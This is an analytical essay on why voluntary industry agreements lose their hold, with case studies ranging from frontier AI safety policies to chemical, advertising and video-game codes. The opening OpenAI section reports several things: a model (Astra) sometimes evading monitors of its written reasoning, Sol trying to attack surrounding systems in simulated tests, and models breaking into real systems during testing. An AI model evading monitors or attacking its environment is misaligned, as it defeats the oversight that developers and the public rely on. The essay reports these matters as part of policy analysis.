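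OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a standard benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. A threshold based on the first benchmark's score would already have stopped distinguishing between models, but experts could still apply the written definition. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest training run.

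OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use of tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

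OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A rival that skipped monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work for the same money, so competition may push companies to cut back on it even if it works well.

The monitoring may also become less effective as models improve, because it relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But if models learned to hide what they were doing, a promise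 to monitor every session could lose much of its value without any change to its wording.

OpenAI has been slower to change the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a broader tightening as its models improved, not just a reaction to the breach. It still applied the April 2025 thresholds when it released Astra two weeks later.

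In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for documenting safety before each large training run and said a framework for these practices was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI presents neither document as a new version of the Preparedness Framework and doesn't seem to have published one. The company has therefore changed its practices faster than its formal promises. A separate document from May 2026 explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation too.

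The 2023 framework set up a dedicated Preparedness team to do this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, the month it disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### Coding the revisions

The table below lists the main changes to the two companies' policies and the reason each company gave. "Learning" means the company changed its view of a risk or of how best to handle it. "Failed measurement" means the company couldn't apply a test or threshold as planned. The table omits OpenAI's unfinished rewrite and any revisions that mostly clarified wording.

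| Version | Change | Type | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 2.0** (October 2024) | Threshold for automated AI research | Added | Learning |
| | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Added | Learning |
| | Autonomous replication no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Weakened | Learning |
| | Six months between full tests, up from three | Weakened | Cost, in staff time |
| | General requirements replace fixed tests and the 6x buffer | Less specific | Failed measurement |
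| | Required outcomes replace lists of ASL-3 safeguards | Less specific | Learning |
| | ASL-2 no longer covers attempts to copy a model by training on its answers | Dropped | Learning |
| **Anthropic 2.1** (March 2025) | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Added | Learning |
| | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped | Learning |
| **Anthropic 2.2** (May 2025) | Security standard excludes more insiders | Weakened | Learning |
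| **Anthropic 3.0** (February 2026) | Unconditional promise to pause | Dropped | Competition, failed measurement, cost |
| | Some duties depend on rivals | Competitor clause | Competition |
| | Risk Reports and public goals | Added | Learning |
| **Anthropic 3.2** (April 2026) | Trust can request outside reviews | Added | None |
| **Anthropic 3.4** (July 2026) | Narrower threshold for automated research | Weakened | Failed measurement |
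| | Fewer staff must receive complete reports | Weakened | Security |
| | Duty to disclose redactions | Added | None |
| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | Persuasion | Dropped | Learning |
| | Misalignment in internal use | Added | Unclear |
| | Safeguards Reports | Added | Learning |
| | Safeguards may change if a rival's are weaker | Competitor clause | Competition |

Of the 21 changes, eight added a risk or a duty, nine weakened or dropped something, two made a requirement less specific, and two introduced competitor clauses. Someone else could reasonably code several rows differently, for example by counting the narrower research threshold as a clarification.

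Learning is the most common reason, with 11 changes, and also the most flattering one a company could give. These changes include five additions, five cuts and one rule that became less specific. This mix gives some support to the companies' claim that they revised their policies as they learned more, since we might expect mostly weaker rules if learning were only an excuse.

Some of these changes matter more than others, which a simple count doesn't show. All eight additions concern new thresholds, reports, reviews or internal risks, and most require a company to examine or disclose something. The promise to pause, by contrast, required Anthropic to give up revenue and perhaps its position in the industry. The change to that promise probably matters more than most of the others put together, and it is one of the three for which competition was a stated reason.

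Two companies also can't represent the whole industry. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of its alert thresholds, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan, according to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). A rule like this will seldom need revising, because it specifies who decides but not what they must do. It could stay unchanged for years, and outsiders would still learn very little from it about how the company would act.

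### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics call version 3.0 a broken promise. Anthropic had said it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the commitment was valuable because it would apply even when stopping was expensive. The company says it met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and it withdrew the unconditional promise before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very costly.

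In the terms used here, this was a revision, not a breach. Anthropic changed the text openly and explained why, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It had always described the policy as a living document. That is a sound defence on compliance, but it would be little comfort to an employee or customer who had relied on the promise. If a company can withdraw a commitment as soon as it looks burdensome, outsiders should give it less weight from the start.

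Anthropic's evidence that rigid rules become outdated is fairly strong. It couldn't measure the 6x buffer, its biology tests stopped giving clear answers, and frequent testing reduced the quality of the tests. These problems justify changing how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, but they don't show what it should do after deciding that one is. Anthropic had found a cautious way to handle uncertainty under the old policy. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a research threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because the judgement had become so difficult.

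The case for dropping the pause therefore rests mainly on competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Whether a pause makes the world more dangerous depends on how rivals respond. For example, if a pause removed 2 units of risk from Anthropic's own models but let careless rivals gain customers and influence that added 3, total risk would rise by 1 unit. If those rivals would have done the same work at the same speed anyway, total risk would fall by 2 units.

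No one has good estimates of those quantities, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers a little evidence. It stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, delayed its largest run until 28 August and still released Astra on 3 September, so a developer can evidently survive a short pause. This doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because a pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident is a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite one.

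Anthropic could have met the same concern with a narrower change, by keeping its promise to pause except when it had clear evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it. Under the clauses it adopted, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead, or strong evidence that its rivals are safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, which Anthropic expects to be common. The narrower exception would then require the company to stop, while the current text allows it to continue.

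## Is technology the cause, or would these agreements have weakened anyway?

An agreement that weakened while technology was changing might have weakened anyway. Anthropic's tests became harder to interpret as its models improved, but the company justified dropping its promise to pause mainly by citing competition. The car repair, advertising and phone agreements also faced several pressures at once.

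There are four main rival explanations:

- The promise was weak from the start and required little that companies weren't already doing.
- Nobody enforced the promise, so companies could ignore it.
- Competition increased, and keeping the promise began to cost companies customers or market share.
- The government lost interest, which removed the legislative threat behind the promise.

These explanations can overlap with each other and with technological change. New technology often brings new competitors, for example, and a government may lose interest because it thinks an agreement has solved the problem.

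### Three tests

One test is to compare clauses that the new technology affected with clauses that it didn't. Suppose carmakers promise to share both fault data and repair manuals with repair shops. Over ten years, as cars go wireless, the share of fault data that shops get as promised falls from 90% to 40%, while the share of manuals falls from 90% to 80%. Poor enforcement, competition and political neglect should affect both promises, so they might explain 10 points of the fall in fault data, and technology would explain the other 40. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the other pressures affect both promises equally. That may be wrong if fault data is worth more to carmakers than manuals are.

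Timing can also help show whether technology is the cause. If it is, an agreement's coverage should fall as companies adopt the technology, whoever is in government. A fall in coverage that follows an election or a failed bill is more likely to have a political cause. This test works only if the technical and political changes happen at clearly different times.

The last test is whether signatories extended the agreement to the new technology where this was cheap. In the threat models, a company accepts a cheap extension even when the chance of a law is small, so a refusal suggests that the threat of a law has almost gone. If companies accept cheap extensions but refuse expensive ones, the obstacle is probably the cost of covering the new technology. Outsiders seldom know that cost, though, and have to guess it from what companies do.

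| Explanation | Clauses the technology didn't affect | When the loss comes | Cheap extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New technology** | Keep working | As companies adopt the technology | Companies accept them |
| **Weak from the start** | Never achieved much | No clear date, as there was little to lose | Companies accept them |
| **Missing enforcement** | Companies break these too | Once companies learn that nobody checks | Companies accept them but may not comply |
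| **More competition** | The expensive ones weaken | When rivals catch up | Companies accept them |
| **Faded government interest** | Weaken too | After a political change | Companies have little reason to accept them |

Of these explanations, only faded government interest clearly predicts that companies will refuse a cheap extension. If they accept one, we still need the other two tests to choose between the remaining explanations.

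### Responsible Care, where technology changed little

We also need to know how voluntary programmes perform when technology changes little. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is a useful comparison. The US trade association adopted it in 1989, with six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and did not name any equipment or process, so it would still cover a plant's pollution if the plant changed its technology.

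King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that facilities had to report to the federal government, and counted only the 246 chemicals on the reporting list throughout that period. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and type.

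Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. In the main comparison of firms, the difference was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That analysis relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study.

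King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members' falling emissions could have mistaken this general trend for a success of the programme.

Firms with higher emissions for their size and sector were more likely to join, which makes it hard to compare members fairly with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods predicted whether a firm would join from the characteristics of its other plants, which should have little direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. They estimated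 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

The same researchers found a benefit for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the underlying accident rate was the same. The true effect is quite uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. Firms may have worked harder on accidents because they pay for much of the damage themselves, whereas ordinary pollution mostly harms other people.

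Until the early 2000s, members didn't need an outside auditor to certify them. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that one of the programme's defenders answered the criticism by pointing to a redesign that replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system". Outside certification became compulsory in 2005. If missing enforcement had been the main problem, members should have improved relative to non-members after that.

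There is little sign that third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect. Auditors may also have certified firms for meeting very modest pollution targets, since the original codes let each firm set its own and the new system may have done the same.

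Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, is good evidence that a voluntary programme can do badly even when new technology hasn't moved anything outside its scope. It is weaker evidence about why agreements lose their hold, because its members never clearly polluted less than non-members, so the programme may have had little effect to lose.

### Other environmental programmes

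*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed research on many voluntary programmes and found mostly small effects. The best results were for 33/50, a US programme in which firms promised to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. One pair of researchers credited it with a 28% cut in its first three years. Others found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when a researcher excluded two chemicals that an international treaty required firms to phase out anyway.

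Energy and climate programmes achieved less. The magazine Resources (2007), summarising case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, put their effect on emissions at under 10%, and typically about 5%. If an agreement cuts emissions by 5% and new technology then takes half of all emissions outside its scope, the lost reduction is only about 2.5% of the total, which researchers could easily miss.

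Two findings support the view that an agreement can weaken for reasons unrelated to technology. The effect of Climate Wise, a US energy programme, lasted two years at most, and Coglianese and Nash suggest that its incentives were too weak. They also conclude that voluntary programmes work best when mandatory rules look likely. For example, the US environmental regulator had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals covered by its 33/50 programme before launching it.

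Some evidence also supports the enforcement explanation. According to *Study* (2008), in the trade publication Environmental Protection, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms. Firms outside voluntary programmes did 7.7% better than participants overall, and 24% better than participants in programmes where firms monitored themselves. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies and found that programmes with more rigorous governance did more to improve participants' environmental performance. Both analyses compare different programmes, so their results may partly reflect which firms chose to join each one. The certification studies are probably better evidence of what an outside check adds, because they followed one programme through a change in its rules.

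### The tests applied to each case

The table treats separate promises, and separate periods of the advertising code, as different cases.

| Case | Key fact | Unaffected clauses | Loss followed | Cheap extensions | Main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car repair, 2014 memorandum** | Shops could still get nearly all repair data through the socket | Held | Technical change | Accepted for electric cars | Technology, through a clause that excluded it | Medium |
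| **Advertising code, 2000–2008** | Full membership fell from 12 to two by 2002 | Weakened | Political change | Only after the FTC's interest returned | Faded government interest, then technology | Medium |
| **Advertising code, 2023–2025** | Members must now offer a choice only where a law requires it | Weakened | New state laws | Accepted | New laws | High |
| **Texting 911** | Carriers met their deadline while people moved to apps | Held | Technical change | Unclear | Technology | High |
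| **911 address database** | Carriers abandoned it after phones could locate themselves | Unclear | Technical change, perhaps | Unclear | Broken promise, perhaps helped by technology | Medium |
| **Consent to share phone location** | Carriers relied on other companies to get consent | Weakened | No technical change | Unclear | Missing enforcement | High |
| **White House AI pledges, 2023** | Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights | Weak | Technical and political change | Accepted in 2026 | Technology for coverage, missing enforcement for compliance | Low |
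| **Anthropic's safety policy** | Anthropic said it couldn't follow the strictest measures alone | Mixed | Technical and political change | Accepted | Competition, then technology | Medium |
| **OpenAI's safety policy** | Controls during development applied only to Critical models | Unclear | Technical change | Accepted in practice, not yet in the text | Technology, or a threshold that was always too high | Low |

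Technology is clearly the main cause in two of the nine cases, car repair and texting 911. It probably or possibly contributed in five more, and had little to do with the other two.

The car repair memorandum excluded telematics from the start, but that gap became large only as cars went wireless, so the agreement's initial weakness doesn't explain on its own why it lost its hold. Confidence in this conclusion is only medium because nobody has measured the effect on repair shops' business.

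The timing test is most useful for the early advertising code. Most full members had left by 2002, three years before the first press report of Flash cookies, so Flash cookies can't explain why they left. The collapse of many internet companies after 2000 may account for some of the departures, which limits confidence in the political explanation.

The 2025 change to the advertising code doesn't fit any of the four rival explanations, because the industry cut back its promises while governments were becoming more interested in privacy.

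The timing test is of little use for the AI pledges because companies began selling agents at about the same time as a new US administration took office and competition between developers grew. The test of unaffected clauses also has a problem, since the low score on model security may partly reflect secrecy.

### Are these cases typical?

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong in most of them. Suppose 20 of 100 agreements lose much of their coverage. If researchers and journalists write about half of the failures but only 5% of the successes, they will describe ten failures and four successes. Their readers would think 71% of agreements fail, when the true figure is 20%.

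The bias could also work in the opposite direction for drift. A sheriff who tracks people's phones makes the news. But when an agreement gradually comes to cover less, nobody breaks a rule and journalists may never notice, so the agreements that drifted furthest could be ones that nobody has studied.

Industries with voluntary codes are also unusual. Nash listed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that they arose in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. All nine cases also come from industries where technology moved quickly. Responsible Care offers a comparison where technology moved more slowly, but King and Lenox warn that it is a single case, even though they studied many firms.

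Technology was clearly the main cause in two of the nine cases, but nine cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even in a random sample, two in nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases come from only four industries and several involve the same companies.

Research on environmental programmes has a similar weakness. Flankova and colleagues combined 103 studies, but these covered only 23 programmes. Coglianese and Nash estimate that there are perhaps 200 government programmes in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union, so researchers may have studied fewer than one in 20.

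Including more programmes doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Howe (2015), in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation*, reports that the conservation group RSPB reviewed more than 150 schemes and found that over 80% performed poorly on at least one measure. That standard is easy to fail. If each scheme had a 42% chance of doing poorly on each of three independent measures, about 80% would do poorly on at least one, even though most would do well on any given measure.

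### What would a fair sample look like?

Researchers should choose agreements from a list that someone compiled without regard to how they turned out. The Dutch government, for instance, commissioned an official evaluation of its negotiated agreements, which numbered more than 70, according to *Conditions for the success of negotiated agreements*. Most Dutch agreements are legally binding, however, so Germany's mostly non-binding ones would be more suitable. The study could then work like this:

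1. Include every agreement on the list that began in a chosen period, even if it soon ended.
2. Record each agreement's scope clause, signatories, enforcement and legislative threat at the time of signing.
3. Ask engineers who don't know what happened to the agreements to rate how much the relevant technology changed over the next ten years.
4. Measure coverage and compliance at the start, after five years and after ten.
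5. Compare agreements in fast-changing and slow-changing industries that had similar enforcement and faced similar threats.

Recording what managers thought of each agreement would also help. *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance* (2011) found that business decision-makers' attitudes were among the factors that explained much of the variation in the results of Dutch agreements.

Suppose half the agreements in fast-changing industries lost much of their coverage, compared with a quarter in slow-changing ones. Researchers would need about 58 agreements in each group, or 116 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Börkey and Lévêque counted well over that many agreements in Europe.

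It would be harder to find out what those agreements covered when they began. Coglianese and Nash note that governments rarely measure performance before a programme starts. Researchers would have to reconstruct the figures from old records, as Dixon did for the advertising code.

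## Which designs keep an agreement current?

Researchers have not yet compared designs on a fair sample of agreements, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Five designs look useful: wording that names a purpose or a harm, review dates with a consequence, gatekeepers that refuse to deal with companies outside the agreement, a law that applies if the agreement fails, and a permanent body with outside members.

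### Name the harm, not the technology

The advertising industry's 2008 code applied to any tool for tracking a browser, so it covered fingerprinting before most people had heard of it. Similarly broad wording can help a promise that depends on a particular stage of development.

Suppose an AI company has promised to "test each model before public release". Like the 2023 White House commitment on testing, this misses internal use and tools added later. It also misses further training. The company could replace it with this:

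> Before anyone uses a model for anything except testing, we will test whether it can carry out or assist serious attacks. We will test it again before any change to its training, tools, permissions or computing power that could materially increase the danger. We will isolate the model during tests, log every change, and record our reasons whenever we decide not to retest.

The sentence on isolation is there because several models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, which a duty to test before use would not have prevented. The list of changes resembles one in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which can require a company to update its report on a model's risks when the model gets further training, additional tools or more computing power at the time of use.

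Each addition makes the promise harder for outsiders to check.

| Wording | What it adds | What someone needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before public release | The original promise | The release date and a published test report |
| Before any use except testing | Internal use | Records of when staff began to use the model |
| Before new tools or permissions | Agents built on an older model | Records of every tool and account the model can reach |
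| Before training or computing changes that could materially increase the danger | Later upgrades | All of these records, and enough expertise to judge which changes were material |

If the company releases two models a year and makes 58 other changes that the new text covers, outsiders can see only two of the 60 occasions when it might have to run a test. An auditor could inspect ten random entries in the log. If the company had skipped six of the 60 tests, the auditor would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one skipped test. But an auditor can't pick an entry the company never made, so the log is useful only if someone compares it with other records, such as computing bills.

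These checks also cost money. Albergotti (2026) reports in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. A routine check should be much cheaper, but even at a tenth of that price, 60 checks a year would cost $2.4 million.

The company could reduce the problem by keeping the old promise alongside the new one. Anyone could then check that a report appeared with each release, and auditors could focus on internal use and upgrades.

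### Review dates need a default

A review date prompts the parties to meet again, but they can disagree and leave the text unchanged. The agreement's default rule then determines what happens to it.

In the invented example from the second section, the old text continued by default. The firm would then pay up to 3 to extend its promise to the new technology, but a full extension would cost 7.

Suppose instead that the whole agreement expires unless the parties update it. The firm would then face possible laws on both technologies, each with an expected cost of 5, so it would accept an updated agreement costing up to 10. The original promise costs 4, which leaves 6 for the extension. The expiry clause doubles what the firm will concede but still doesn't produce the full update.

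Expiry is also risky for the other side, because a repair shop that depends on data from the socket may prefer an outdated agreement to none. A carmaker that knows this can refuse to compromise. The parties could instead let a neutral person choose between their two proposed texts, but companies may be reluctant to give an outsider that much power.

The car repair memorandum had a limited version of an expiry clause, since the repair groups' promise to oppose new state laws lapsed. The lapse freed the groups to campaign, but it didn't oblige the carmakers to offer anything.

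### Gatekeepers and video game ratings

The US video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games. The board gives each game an age rating and a short description of its content. No federal law requires a rating, but the main console makers don't allow unrated games on their machines, and large retail chains generally won't stock them. A publisher that wants to reach most console players therefore has to take part.

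An M ("Mature") rating means that a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over. The FTC tested whether shops respected the rating by sending children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy M-rated games without a parent. In the winter of 2005–06, for example, the children visited 406 shops in 43 states.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005–06 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Children able to buy an M-rated game** | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |

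By 2012, games had the best record of any product the FTC tested. Children bought tickets to R-rated films in 24% of attempts, R-rated DVDs in 30%, and music CDs with an explicit-content warning in 47%.

#### Who deserves the credit?

The console makers' rule ensured that games had ratings, but it can't explain why fewer children could buy M-rated games. The rule was already in place in 2000, when 85% of the children who tried to buy one succeeded. The improvement came from the shops. In the 2005–06 test, national chains sold M-rated games to 35% of the children, while local and regional shops sold them to 63%.

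Most of the large retailers belonged to an ESRB council that sent its own undercover shoppers to members twice a year, according to the FTC (2009). Target's results in 2012 suggest that this sort of attention to games mattered. Its staff refused all 37 attempts to buy M-rated games but allowed 51% of attempts to buy R-rated DVDs, which also carry an age limit of 17. If Target had become more careful about age limits in general, we would expect its staff to have refused more of the DVD purchases.

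The board's own checks don't seem to have overstated shops' compliance. Kotaku reported that the board's November 2007 survey found 76% compliance, slightly below the 80% the FTC found in 2008.

Shops may also have feared a law. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported that many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban sales of violent or sexually explicit games to minors. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, which made similar laws much harder to pass. The FTC's next test, in spring 2012, found the same 13% as before. The shops therefore kept their good record after the strongest threat of a law had passed, at least for a year, although the FTC was still watching them.

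Nobody has measured how much console makers and shops each contributed, and their contributions multiply. If console makers ensured that 95% of games had a rating, and shops refused 87% of children who tried to buy the M-rated ones, the system would stop about 83% of sales of mature games to children (0.95 × 0.87). Shops would have fewer ratings to enforce without the console makers, and a rating would only be advice to parents if shops didn't enforce it.

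#### From boxes to apps

The FTC tested only packaged games, so the 13% figure doesn't cover downloads. App stores also carried far more games than the board's staff could review individually. For a packaged game, the publisher describes the content and submits footage, and trained raters assign a rating before the game goes on sale.

In 2013 the board and its foreign counterparts set up the International Age Rating Coalition, which uses an automated questionnaire instead:

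1. The developer answers questions about violence, sex, gambling and other content.
2. Software applies the rating rules of each participating country or region to the same answers.
3. The app store shows each customer the rating for their region.
4. Rating boards check some of the answers after release and can correct the rating.

Google's app store adopted the system in 2015, and the console makers use it for downloaded games, but Apple has its own age ratings. The board could design a system for apps, but it covered only the stores that chose to use it. The automated system also relies more on developers' honesty, since nobody reviews most games before release.

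Games changed again as more of them began to make money from in-game purchases, including "loot boxes", whose contents players discover only after paying. After a public outcry, the board added a label for in-game purchases in 2018. It added a more specific one for random items in 2020, when loot boxes had already been common for years. The labels inform parents but don't limit what a child can spend.

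The ratings kept up partly because each update was cheap. Publishers can answer another question or print another label at little cost, but a promise to remove loot boxes could have cost some of them much of their income. The case shows that gatekeepers can keep a disclosure scheme current, but it is weaker evidence that they could do the same for a promise that requires companies to give up revenue.

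AI has possible gatekeepers too, such as cloud companies and government buyers, which could refuse models that no outsider has tested. But a developer wouldn't need any gatekeeper's approval for a model it uses only on its own computers.

### A law behind the promise

In *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, Rubinstein argues that regulators can use co-regulation as a middle course between a voluntary code and detailed government rules. Companies write much of the code, and the government approves and enforces it. US law on children's online privacy, for example, treats a company that follows an approved industry programme as having complied with the statute. Rubinstein judges this arrangement better than a purely voluntary code on matters such as enforcement and free-riding, but finds several weaknesses in it.

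California and the European Union now use versions of this approach for AI. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The EU's Code of Practice is optional, but its signatories use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
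|---|---|---|
| **When a company changes its policy** | It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | It must record how and why it made any change, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
| **Regular review** | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the policy may have become inadequate |
| **Limit on weaker terms** | No minimum standard for safeguards | The policy must remain at least "state-of-the-art" |
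| **When a model changes** | A new public report if the company releases a substantially modified version | An updated risk report before a deliberate change reaches the market, if it materially undermines the old assessment |
| **Internal use** | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Continuous risk assessment, including during development |

Under SB 53, a company must follow its published policy or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it can change the policy without the state's permission. A company could delete a promise to pause development and still comply, provided it published its reasons. The law therefore penalizes companies for breaking their promises but does little to stop them from weakening those promises. It may even encourage loose wording like that Anthropic adopted in 2024, since a vague promise is harder to break. The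 law firm DLA Piper (2025) also points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

The EU Code makes it harder for a company to weaken its terms, because the company would have to argue that its new policy was still state-of-the-art. The company and the AI Office may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. The Code is also better designed to catch drift, because a serious incident or near miss can trigger a review even if it involved a similar model from another company. The review must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, as well as what it does now.

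The Code of Practice is only a partial safeguard, because companies can choose another way to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers include demanding information and recalling models.

#### Who checks the companies?

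The version of California's law that the Assembly considered in 2025 required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The Legislature also removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This matters most for internal use, about which outsiders have little information.

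In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) views SB 53 more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But California still has to decide how detailed companies' policies should be and how to sort through incident reports, and it needs more capacity to assess models. Another California law, passed in early September 2026, creates a framework for independent organisations that can test models before release. It could supply some of the missing checks, though tests before release would come too late for models that companies already use internally.

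#### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, is the policy that SB 53 requires. OpenAI says its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law.

The penalty for breaking a company's own framework therefore probably applies to the May document and not to the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, California would need other grounds to act. It might have them, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But that ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it may not cover a promise that a company made sincerely and later abandoned.

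Separate documents can make it easier to keep the most ambitious promises, which a cautious legal department might remove if every promise carried a penalty. But the public may think the law covers the whole safety policy when it covers only part of it. A simple table showing which promises are legally binding would help.

### A standing body for AI

A standing body can update rules between formal reviews, and outside members can raise problems that companies would rather ignore. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standing body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates US brokerage firms under government supervision.

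The proposed body would have independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board, and industry would provide most of its funding. It would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier, and would replace tests as they became outdated, perhaps every three months at first. Companies would initially submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before companies could offer it in the United States.

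Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared this with two rival plans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured an international forum led by the United States.

The federal version of the standards body soon met legal and political obstacles. Fortune (2026) noted that only the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then stalled.

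Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with an AI safety body without government oversight. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had not said how it would enforce the standards.

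The body's scope was also unsettled. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the founders did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though stronger models from those developers could qualify later. The working group had not agreed whether the body should run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's AI centre.

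FINRA is a strong model because brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it by law. But a company that disliked a ruling by the AI body could leave, as most full members left the advertising industry's association after 2000. Even if outside experts updated the tests every three months, they would have no influence over companies that had left.

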